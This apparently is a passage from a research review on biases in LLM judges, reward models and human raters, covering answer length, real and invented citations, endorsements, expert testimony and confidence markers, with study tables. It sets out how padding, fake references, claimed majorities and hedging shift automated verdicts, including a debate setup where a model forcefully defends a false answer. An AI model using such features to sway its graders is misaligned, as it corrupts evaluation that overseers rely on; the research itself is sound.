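LLM judges released in 2024 and 2025 varied in whether they favored longer answers. Soumik had five of them compare 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long. The longer versions were meant to be no better, so a fair judge would have called a tie. His score subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) favored the longer version. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter version (−0.12).

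Soumik also cut 25 complete answers short, so that the longer version contained more information. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore rewarded useful length without rewarding padding. The other three favored the longer version in both tests, so they may have chosen the complete answers partly for their length.

Some reward models also favored shorter answers, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, using solutions that a language model had rewritten to be at least two to three times longer. Four of them identified the correct solution more often when it was concise (75 to 85% of the time) than when it was long (56 to 71%). The fifth, built on an older language model called DeBERTa, identified the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was long but only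 49.5% when it was concise. A short solution to such a problem already contains everything a reader needs, which may be why the four did not share the preference for length that Bharadwaj and colleagues found on general questions.

The October 2026 test by Lukassen and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of a reversal. It used 500 questions like the problem about the price of a pen. The padded version of the better answer to that problem added phrases such as "interestingly enough" and ended by firmly concluding that the pen costs exactly $1. The table shows how padding an answer changed the share of verdicts in its favor, in percentage points.

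| Judge | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (2024 group) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |

All five 2026 judges chose the better answer less often when it was padded. Their excess ranged from 10 to 19 verdicts in 100, and all five met the researchers' threshold for a bias despite an instruction to ignore length. Only three of the eight typed decision models met it. Padding the worse answer, as in the original CALM test, had little effect on the 2026 judges because they rarely chose that answer anyway.

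The judges may not have been wrong. The better answers in this test were better because they were clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear. Switching to a short answer in rambling slang is a mistake only if readers would still prefer the padded one. Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human votes on these items, so their results show that the judges react strongly to padding, but not how far people share that reaction.

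Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They tested 21 LLM judges, including several released in early 2026, on answers from MT-Bench, a standard benchmark. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero. But extra length in ordinary answers like these can be useful detail or padding, so a judge that rewards detail and penalizes padding could have a correlation near zero because the two effects cancel out. Norman and colleagues also note that they used only one set of instructions for judging pairs.

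The general claim that LLM judges prefer longer answers is therefore out of date, though it still appears in guidance for developers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) states that judges prefer longer responses even when the extra content is irrelevant or repetitive, and recommends telling them to penalize unnecessary length. The judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested already penalize longer answers, so this instruction could strengthen that bias. A length-controlled win rate is safer in this respect because it uses regression to estimate the effect of length from the judge's own verdicts, and can correct for a preference in either direction.

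Lukassen and colleagues did not test jargon or vagueness. Judges that have learned to reject repetition may still favor an answer that mentions many topics without explaining any, because it contains no repetition.

### Length and human judges

People also tend to vote for longer answers on public websites. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how strong this tendency is on four sites that ask visitors to choose between two answers. Each site's researchers used a regression to estimate how features such as length were related to the votes.

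| Site | What people vote on | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena | Answers based on scientific papers | 0.141 |
| Chatbot Arena | General chatbot answers | 0.25 |
| Vision Arena | Answers about images | 0.27 |
| Search Arena | Answers from models that search the web | 0.33 |

Each extra unit of length on the regression's scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.39 when the coefficient is 0.33, and by about 1.15 when it is 0.141. Zhao and colleagues conclude that length bias is weaker on SciArena. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who may have looked more closely at the content. But SciArena also removes formatting and gives all answers a similar style, so the voters' expertise may not be the reason.

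A positive coefficient does not show that padding swayed these voters. Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes involving o3, an OpenAI model that ranked first on the site, and found that its answers explained the cited papers in more detail and used more precise technical terms. Both can be good reasons for a researcher to prefer an answer. Technical terms might put off a general reader, however, as they did most of the people who judged the jargon pairs for Bharadwaj and colleagues.

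Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, compared human and LLM judges directly by having native speakers of ten Indian languages and GPT-4 assess the same 21,690 pairs of answers. Both slightly favored longer answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time, and people chose it slightly more often. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suggest that very long answers may have contained gibberish, because the models that wrote them were less fluent in these languages.

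On ordinary answers, then, people were at least as drawn to length as an LLM judge of the time. This fits the view that models share human weaknesses, though the preference may not be a weakness. But in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly rejected answers that had been deliberately lengthened using GPT-4o. The results probably differ because longer answers usually contain more information, which people want, while deliberate lengthening adds little that is useful. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4 when they compared detailed answers with repetitive ones.

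In 1984, the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, who developed the elaboration likelihood model, published two experiments on the number of arguments in a message. In one, students read either three or nine arguments, which were either all strong or all weak. The number of arguments had more effect on students with little personal stake in the issue, while the quality of the arguments had more effect on those with a greater stake. Readers who don't care much about a subject may therefore treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is good.

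These experiments suggest that people with little at stake should be easier to impress with a long answer. They did not test padding, though, because even a weak argument adds content. The paid voters who judged length for Bharadwaj and colleagues had no personal stake in the questions, yet they usually chose the shorter version. Having to justify every vote in writing may have made them read more carefully than visitors who only click on the answer they prefer.

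## Citations and expert endorsement

A citation can be a good reason to prefer an answer, because the reader can use it to check a claim. It can also sway a judge who never checks. An invented reference only appears to support a claim. Real references can provide actual support, but a judge may reward their number or variety without checking whether they back the claims beside them. A judge swayed by an expert's approval is relying on the expert's reputation. Researchers have studied real references mainly through votes between pairs of answers, invented references through experiments on LLM judges, and expert approval through mock trials.

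### The number and variety of references

Hou and colleagues studied how people and LLM judges weigh citations in scientific answers. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers vote, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by 31 PhD-level annotators. Four openly available models judged the same pairs in both orders. Three were general models (Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 3-27B and Qwen3-30B), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, was a reward model. The models were prompted to consider the "appropriate use of citations".

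The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that point to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2. An answer that cites one paper seven times and three others once each has ten citations, but a variety of only about 1.36.

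For SciArena, the regression had this form:

log odds that A wins = β₁(extra variety in A) + β₂(extra citations in A) + β₃(greater age of A's sources) + β₄(extra length of A) + β₅(extra unique content in A) + group effects

Unique content is the part of one answer with no close match in meaning in the other. The group effects account for differences between the models that wrote the answers, between subjects, and between question types. Without them, a strong model that happened to cite widely could make wide citation look persuasive.

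The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning on SciArena changed when its lead in a feature grew by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Judge | Variety | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
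| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

People preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. Both can hold because variety depends only on how an answer divides its citations among its sources. If variety stays the same, adding citations mostly means citing the same sources again, so people may dislike repeated citations rather than long reference lists. This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that extra citations helped an answer very slightly (a coefficient of 0.039) in their own analysis of SciArena votes, which did not measure variety.

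All four models favored variety about three to four times as strongly as people did. They also responded two to four times as strongly to unique content, which is closer to a real merit. These gaps don't necessarily show that LLM judges are easier to sway, because human votes come from many people with different tastes, so any feature predicts them less well. When a second expert judged a sample of SciArena pairs, the two experts agreed only 82% of the time.

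Dividing each judge's response to variety by its response to unique content gives a fairer comparison. The ratio is 0.42 for people, 0.38 for Gemma and 0.34 for Qwen, so Gemma and Qwen did not give variety unusual weight. Llama (0.66) and Skywork (0.77) gave it more. The human ratio is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for people's response to variety runs from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

In ResearchQA, variety influenced people's choices at least as much as the models' choices. One standard deviation more variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points with people, 8.8 with Gemma and 7.8 with Llama, but had no significant effect with Qwen or Skywork. People again preferred fewer citations (−6.5 points), while the number of citations had no clear effect on any model's choices. These estimates are also imprecise because there are so few pairs.

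Hou and colleagues suggest that the differences would shrink if LLM judges, like the human voters, could open the cited papers. But one of the clearest gaps does not depend on access to the papers. Some ResearchQA answers contained a numbered citation with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cited. An answer lost 10.1 points with people for each standard deviation of extra mismatches, but the mismatches had no measurable effect on any of the models. Finding such an error only requires comparing the text with the list, and the models had both. Similarly, the models that Pradhan and Goley tested could spot impossible statistics but often did not discount them.

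These results are correlations, so Hou and colleagues also altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving its text unchanged. All four models chose the altered answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points, when the list had future dates, wrong past dates or titles with scrambled words. Shuffling the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles lowered that rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two models.

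The models therefore react to the contents of a reference list, but they probably do not check it as a careful reader would. Every model penalized an answer more for a wrong past year than for a future year, although a paper cannot come from the future. The random past years may have made the sources look outdated. A judge that favors recent research would penalize that whether or not it had noticed an error.

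### Citations that do not support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes from the spring of 2025 on the website of that name, where visitors compare chatbots that can search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and judge whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues did much the same for SciArena, but put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. The table gives the regression coefficients for both sites.

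| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| More contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |

Visitors to Search Arena rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, while researchers on SciArena preferred answers whose citations backed their claims. Miroyan and colleagues found that the irrelevant citations involved sources on loosely related topics, invented connections, and claims that went slightly beyond what the source contained. A reader would have to open the cited page to notice most of these faults.

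The visitors tended to favor answers that cited community blogs, social media, or technical sites such as Stack Overflow, and to reject answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question is about current events. The visitors may have looked at the names of the sources without reading the sources themselves.

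Expertise probably explains part of the difference between the two sites. SciArena's first voters, all published researchers, had an hour of training before voting. Researchers may recognize a cited paper and remember what it found, and they have a professional interest in whether a citation is correct. Both points fit the elaboration likelihood model.

The two sites also differed in how the competing models got their material. On Search Arena, each model ran its own search, and models that retrieved more pages tended to cite more of them. Sonar-pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to use a large amount of search material and 57.6% when set to use a medium amount. An answer with many citations, even if some were irrelevant, may therefore have been better informed. On SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages from the literature, so extra citations did not mean that a model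 had found more.

This difference could explain why irrelevant citations had a positive coefficient on Search Arena, but not why they had a negative one on SciArena. If SciArena's voters had ignored whether citations supported the claims, the coefficient should have been close to zero. Either the voters noticed the irrelevant citations, or the answers containing them were worse in other ways. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by replacing a supporting citation with an irrelevant one in the same text and showing both versions to researchers and ordinary visitors.

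LLM judges do not match the researchers' choices very well. Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best, o3, agreed with the human voter 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test does not show how much of the disagreement was about citations.

### Invented references

Lukassen and colleagues tested judges with fake citations, which gave neither answer any real support. For each of 150 questions, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous politician or scientist. The researchers added these first to the worse answer and then to the better one. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

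| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Median LLM judge of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
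| Median typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with citations, as the original CALM benchmark's creators had expected LLM judges to do. All five judges from 2026 favored answers without them. GPT-6.1 Sol had the strongest preference. It chose the answer without the citation 94% of the time when that answer was better and 73% of the time when it was worse. When the better answer had the citation, the excess for the 2026 judges ranged from 26 to 35 verdicts in 100, well above the researchers' threshold for a bias.

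The judges may have been right to distrust an invented source, as Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge. A fabricated reference is a serious fault because it can mislead anyone who relies on it. The researchers also added the citation after the answers had been labeled better or worse. If the two answers were similar in quality to begin with, the one with the fabricated source may have become the worse one.

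This defense would be stronger if the judges had reacted mainly to obviously false citations. Some of the quotations were absurd, such as Nelson Mandela's supposed remark about a bird leaving its nest, but the invented books looked more ordinary. One reference for the same question was to *The Journey of Avian Life* by J. Barnett, published in 2017. A judge without access to a library catalog can suspect that such a book does not exist, but cannot establish it. Yet when the citation was on the better answer, the median 2026 judge kept its original verdict about as often for books (60%) as for quotations (59%). It kept its verdict somewhat more often for web addresses (69%). Typed decision models kept 76% of their verdicts for books and 65% for quotations, so the defense fits them a little better.

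When the citation was on the better answer, typed decision models reversed even verdicts they had originally given with high confidence. A reader might reasonably mark down a correct and complete answer for a doubtful source, but still prefer it to a clearly worse one.

Another possibility is that the judges penalized how the citation looked. The researchers put each one in parentheses at the end of an answer, sometimes after a single simple sentence that needed no source. The 2026 judges also penalize padding, so they may have treated the citation as clutter. They may not penalize references that belong in an answer. The models that Hou and colleagues tested favored varied citations, but these were spread through long scientific answers, and both answers in every pair contained citations.

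Adding real citations to the same answers would help decide between these explanations. If a judge rejected only the invented citations, and had some way of telling them apart from the real ones, it would be showing good judgment. If it rejected both, it would be biased against this way of citing sources and could penalize an honest answer for naming its source.

Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human votes on the same answers, so their study doesn't show whether people share the reaction. They do cite an earlier experiment, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), in which fake references swayed both people and LLM judges. If people still trust such references, models and people now react in opposite directions, which would support the view that different things sway them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results fit the view that models share human weaknesses, so which view holds may depend on the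 age of the model.

### Endorsements given to LLM judges

Lukassen and colleagues ran two tests in which the worse answer had an endorsement with no source to check. One added a sentence claiming that 60 to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The other replaced the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, giving the worse answer the name of a strong model and the better answer the name of a weak, older one.

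The claimed majority increased the share of verdicts for the worse answer by 17 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by only 1 to 9 points for the 2026 LLM judges. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy" and chose the better answer. The claim had a much larger effect on some typed decision models, moving Perplexity Decider by 26 points and Clef by 27, although both are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which moved by 9. Larger majorities had more effect on every typed decision model. The famous names had little effect on most of the 2026 LLM judges, which were instructed not to favor particular names, but Claude Haiku 5.5 moved by 10 points towards the answer with the stronger model's name.

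These judges therefore favored an endorsed answer slightly, if at all, but strongly avoided an answer with an invented citation. An expert's approval may affect judges differently from either, because experts are more likely than a crowd to be right about a technical question. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang and colleagues) included a claim of expert validation among its persuasive sentences, but most of the detailed evidence on expert status comes from studies of people.

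### Jurors and expert witnesses

In 2016, the psychologists Sloman and Rabb reported that people feel they understand a phenomenon better when they hear that scientists understand it, even if nobody has explained it to them. They called this the community of knowledge effect. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, Jones and Haga (2025) repeated the experiment and then adapted it to a courtroom setting.

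In the first study, 291 online participants read short news reports about invented discoveries, such as stalactites that hum or desert stones that melt in water. Some reports added that scientists fully understood the phenomenon, and others that they did not, but none explained it. Participants thought they understood the phenomenon better when they were told that scientists understood it. The statement about scientists accounted for about 12% of the variation in these scores (η² = 0.12). Participants also trusted the finding more (η² = 0.10) and believed more strongly that it was real (η² = 0.09).

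Citing a local newspaper rather than an academic journal made no overall difference to these ratings. However, what the report said about the scientists' understanding affected participants' own sense of understanding more when the source was the newspaper (0.19) than when it was the journal (0.06). Jones and Haga suggest that people may rely more on such statements when they have fewer other signs of credibility.

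The second study had 396 participants eligible for jury service. They read about a hearing in which a forensic evaluator testified on whether a defendant had acted intentionally. The evaluator had used "Cognitive Intent Imaging", a technique the researchers had invented. In one version the evaluator understood how it worked and could explain it, and in the other they could not. Participants received no explanation in either version.

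| Rating | Evaluator does not understand | Evaluator understands | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the testimony (0–100) | 32 | 47 | 0.08 |
| Weight of the technique (0–100) | 23 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Trustworthiness of the evaluator (5–50) | 23.6 | 30.7 | 0.10 |
| Participant's own understanding (1–5) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.07 |

The 15-point difference in the weight of the testimony is a little over half a standard deviation. Participants also agreed with the evaluator's opinion more often when the evaluator understood the technique, though 61% of all participants disagreed with the opinion.

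It is less clear that the evaluator's claim swayed anyone improperly. An expert who admits to not understanding a technique gives jurors a good reason to ignore its results, though Jones and Haga acknowledge that a real expert would be unlikely to admit this in court. The study had no version in which the evaluator said nothing about understanding the technique, so the difference could come from the claim raising the ratings, the admission lowering them, or both. The rise in participants' own sense of understanding is harder to defend, because they had learned nothing about how the technique worked.

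The evaluator's experience made no significant difference. Half the participants read that the evaluator had one year of experience, and half read that it was more than 15. The lack of a difference may be partly because the evaluator always had a doctorate and specialist training. Some participants also missed the information, and 32 failed both questions that checked whether they remembered the evaluator's opinion and experience.

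Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, also found that an expert's background mattered less than one might expect. Across three studies, 1,853 mock jurors read testimony about touch DNA, which people leave on objects they handle. The researchers varied whether the expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree. In two studies they also varied whether the expert had personally processed the evidence, and in two they varied the expert's gender. They asked jurors how satisfying they found the expert's explanation, and in the third study they made it more or less satisfying by changing its clarity, fluency and confidence.

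Satisfaction with the explanation was the only consistent predictor of how expert the witness seemed, and perceived expertise predicted verdicts that agreed with the testimony. The expert's education and contact with the evidence sometimes affected satisfaction but did not consistently change verdicts. The expert's gender had no consistent influence.

These jurors appear to have judged what the expert said more than who the expert was, which is what courts want. But people who lack the knowledge to assess the science may feel satisfied with a bad explanation. Where the researchers only measured satisfaction, the direction of influence is also uncertain, because jurors who already believe an expert may be more likely to call the explanation satisfying.

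Earlier research cited by Gittings and colleagues found that jurors rely more on credentials when the science is more complex, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. This may explain why other studies have found that prestigious degrees or long experience help an expert. In both recent papers, every witness had already appeared before the court as an expert, so the results suggest that modest differences between experts have little effect on jurors. They do not show how jurors would respond to the same claim with and without an expert's approval, which is the comparison a tester makes when adding an endorsement to an answer for an LLM judge.

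## Confidence and hedging

Confidence is harder to classify than padding or an invented reference, because an honest statement of certainty is evidence. If a doctor says "I'm sure" only when the diagnosis is clear, the patient learns something from hearing it. Researchers call phrases such as "I am certain" and "I'm not sure" epistemic markers. A judge should use these markers only when they are reliable, so a judge that never reacts to confidence is not necessarily a good one.

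Bayes' rule gives the weight that a marker deserves:

odds that the answer is right = earlier odds × P(marker | right) / P(marker | wrong)

If a writer adds "I am sure" to 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the phrase doubles the odds that an answer is right. An answer that seemed 50% likely to be right is then 67% likely to be. If the writer adds the phrase to 80% of both, it doesn't help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. It also doesn't help a judge who already has the answer key.

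The uncertainty markers that language models write deserve little weight. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated how confident 13 models were when they used each marker. They asked each question several more times and counted how often the new responses contradicted the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's average confidence when using a marker predicted its confidence on similar questions with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, but the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different set of questions.

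Most models seemed to rank their markers consistently across sets, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but usually little from which hedge it chooses.

### Adding certainty and doubt to fixed answers

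The most detailed test of how LLM judges respond to confidence and hedging is EMBER (Epistemic Marker Benchmark for Evaluator Robustness), which Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took the 20 phrases of certainty and 20 phrases of doubt that language models used most often, and had GPT-4o work them into existing answers without changing the content. Team members checked the edited answers and corrected 2 to 4% of them.

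Half of the benchmark consists of 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct. Since the judge has the reference answer, the marker should not affect its decision. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of marker changed the share of GPT-4's answers that the judge accepted.

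| Judge | Certainty, right answer | Doubt, right answer | Certainty, wrong answer | Doubt, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −4.9 | −47.2 | −14.8 | −40.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.4 | −3.0 | −5.8 | −8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4.7 | −5.2 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.3 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −19.0 | −1.2 | −6.5 |

Expressions of doubt made every judge reject more answers, right or wrong, so accuracy fell on right answers and rose on wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 92.7% to 73.7% on right answers and rose from 82.1% to 88.6% on wrong answers. It also became worse at telling the two apart, as its d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, fell from about 2.4 to 1.8. A more lenient threshold would therefore not have fully restored its performance. The effect was smaller on the Bing chatbot's answers, where doubt lowered accuracy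 on right answers by 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 25.8 for Llama-3-8B.

Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that tended to favor answers with markers. But their separate results for the two question sets show that it accepted fewer right answers when those answers expressed doubt. The main results appear to swap GPT-4 Turbo's figures for right and wrong answers, and the table above corrects this.

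Some of the hedging phrases may have changed what an answer claims. "Seems unlikely" made up 6.7% of them, and a judge could reasonably read it as a denial. Another 10.3% were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could read as a refusal to answer. If a judge rejected every right answer that contained either phrase, its accuracy on right answers would fall by about 16 points. This could explain most of GPT-4o's 19-point drop, but not most of Llama-3-8B's 47-point drop.

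The other half of EMBER has 823 pairs of answers to instructions such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds. In each pair, one answer is right and the other is wrong, and the judge has no answer key. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | No markers | Certainty on the right answer | Doubt on the right answer | Certainty on the wrong answer | Doubt on the wrong answer |
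|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 81.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 95.1% | 96.2% |

All five judges preferred plain answers to ones that claimed certainty, and preferred both to doubtful ones. Adding "I am certain" to a wrong answer therefore made it less likely to win. A judge without an answer key might reasonably use Bayes' rule to penalize doubt, since doubtful answers may be wrong more often. But the same reasoning would normally favor answers that claim certainty, so it doesn't explain why the judges penalized both.

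A plain statement may already sound confident, so adding "undoubtedly" could make a reader wonder why the writer needed to say so. Some of the added phrases were also clumsy. One correct answer in the benchmark reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", and a judge may have disliked the awkward wording more than the confidence.

On these pairs, stronger models' judgments changed less. When the right answer expressed doubt, GPT-4o dropped 5 points and Llama-3-8B dropped 30. When the judges had an answer key, the pattern was less regular, and GPT-4o dropped far more than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on right answers that expressed doubt.

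Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% when the researchers added expressions of doubt to its answers alone. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that the weaker model was much better. Warning the judges that expressions of confidence or doubt may be deceptive, or having them reason before giving a verdict, reduced the effect in EMBER but did not remove it.

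### People marking the same answers

In EMBER's human comparison, nine people recruited through a university marked 100 of the factual answers against the answer key, with three people marking each version. They were right 87.3% of the time for answers with no markers and for answers that expressed certainty, and 87.0% of the time for answers that expressed doubt.

With right and wrong answers combined in the same way, GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set fell from about 90% to 80% when the answers contained doubt. This supports the view that LLM judges are easier to sway than people, at least for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. It does not show that people are harder to sway than steadier models such as GPT-4 Turbo, whose accuracy fell by only about 2 points. With about 300 human verdicts for each version, the margin of error on a difference is around 5 points, so the experiment could miss an equally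 small dislike of doubt in people.

The task also made it easy for people to ignore confidence. They only had to check whether a name or date matched the key, and the instructions told them to do so. The result does not show how they would have voted if they had been unable to check.

### Tests on newer judges

The judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, a 2025 study of automated hiring, gave language models interview answers with the same technical content in a confident or a hedged style. Llama 70B credited 7 of 11 confident answers with at least basic understanding, and praised 5 of them for exceptional competency or deep understanding. It credited none of the hedged answers with clear understanding. This is a small sample. People hedge partly because of their culture, gender and professional training, so a judge that marks down hedging may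 mark down some groups of applicants.

A larger test covers 18 judges, including several from 2025. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and had a model rewrite them. The worse answer became more assertive and the better one less so. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

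| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Four models trained specially as judges | 26.3 to 68.4% |
| Seven reward models | 6.3 to 28.1% |

General models with strong reasoning did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prometheus-7B, a model trained to evaluate answers, had the highest rate at 68.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such training may teach a model to rely on superficial features. The four specialist judges are also small, which may be part of the reason.

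Because both answers changed, these figures can't show whether the judges rewarded the worse answer's assertiveness or only penalized the better answer's new hesitancy. EMBER points to a penalty for hesitancy. In its closest equivalent test, with doubt on the right answer and certainty on the wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed about 21% of its correct verdicts. It did even worse when the certainty marker was removed from the wrong answer, so the certainty had not helped that answer.

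The true rates may be higher or lower than those in the table. Zhou and colleagues discarded any pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict no longer matched the human ranking after the rewrite. This removed rewrites that had changed the quality of the answers, but probably also some that had swayed Gemini without changing the quality, so the rates may be too low. They could also be too high if some changed verdicts are ordinary inconsistency. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

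In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges identical summaries, so the correct verdict was a tie. Confident styling still shifted the verdicts and explanations. Newer judges are steadier than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but confident wording can still affect a comparison between otherwise equal options.

### Sounding confident and being well calibrated

A judge needs to assess calibration, or how well a writer's stated confidence matches how often the writer is right. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether LLM judges can do this. They had 21 judges, including models from 2026, compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 qualities. They then checked which qualities went with the answer that each dataset's own labels marked as better. Most of these labels record human preferences, while others come from AI models or depend on correctness.

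The answer that a judge called more confident was preferred 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the one it called better calibrated and 54% for the one with more hedging. A judge that automatically marked down hedging would therefore have disagreed with the preference labels slightly more often than it agreed. These are correlations, so confident answers may win because their writers had good reason to be confident.

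Cao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each quality predicted the judges' own verdicts. Calibration is the quality that ought to matter, and it ranked 7th of the 87, ahead of confidence at 35th and hedging at 70th. But when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was better calibrated only 62% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They still agreed 84% of the time on which answer was more confident and 89% on which hedged more.

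A judge can identify hedging from the text alone, but to assess whether an answer's confidence is justified, it must determine whether the answer is correct. A judge may also rate an answer as well calibrated because it already prefers that answer. If so, calibration ratings predict verdicts partly because both reflect the same preference.

### A confident falsehood against a plain truth

In EMBER, the confidence is a single phrase added to a finished answer. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested judges with whole arguments written to sound certain. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. Another, told to admit no doubt, forcefully defended a false answer, and neither could reply to the other.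 A third copy read both arguments in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers wanted to count a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one. They combined the judge's rating, converted to a fraction, with the probability that the model assigned to its choice. A judge that rates itself 4 out of 5 and gives its choice a probability of 0.92 has a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. They then calculated:

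CW-POR = Σ (cᵢ for each question on which the judge was fooled) / Σ (cᵢ for all questions)

The confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR) weights each question i by the judge's combined confidence, cᵢ. Suppose a judge is fooled on one of four questions, with a confidence of 0.9, and is right on the other three, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. Its unweighted rate is 25%, but its CW-POR is 0.9/2.5, or 36%. A weighted rate above the unweighted one means that the judge was more confident, on average, when it was wrong, so a user could not rely on low confidence as a warning of errors.

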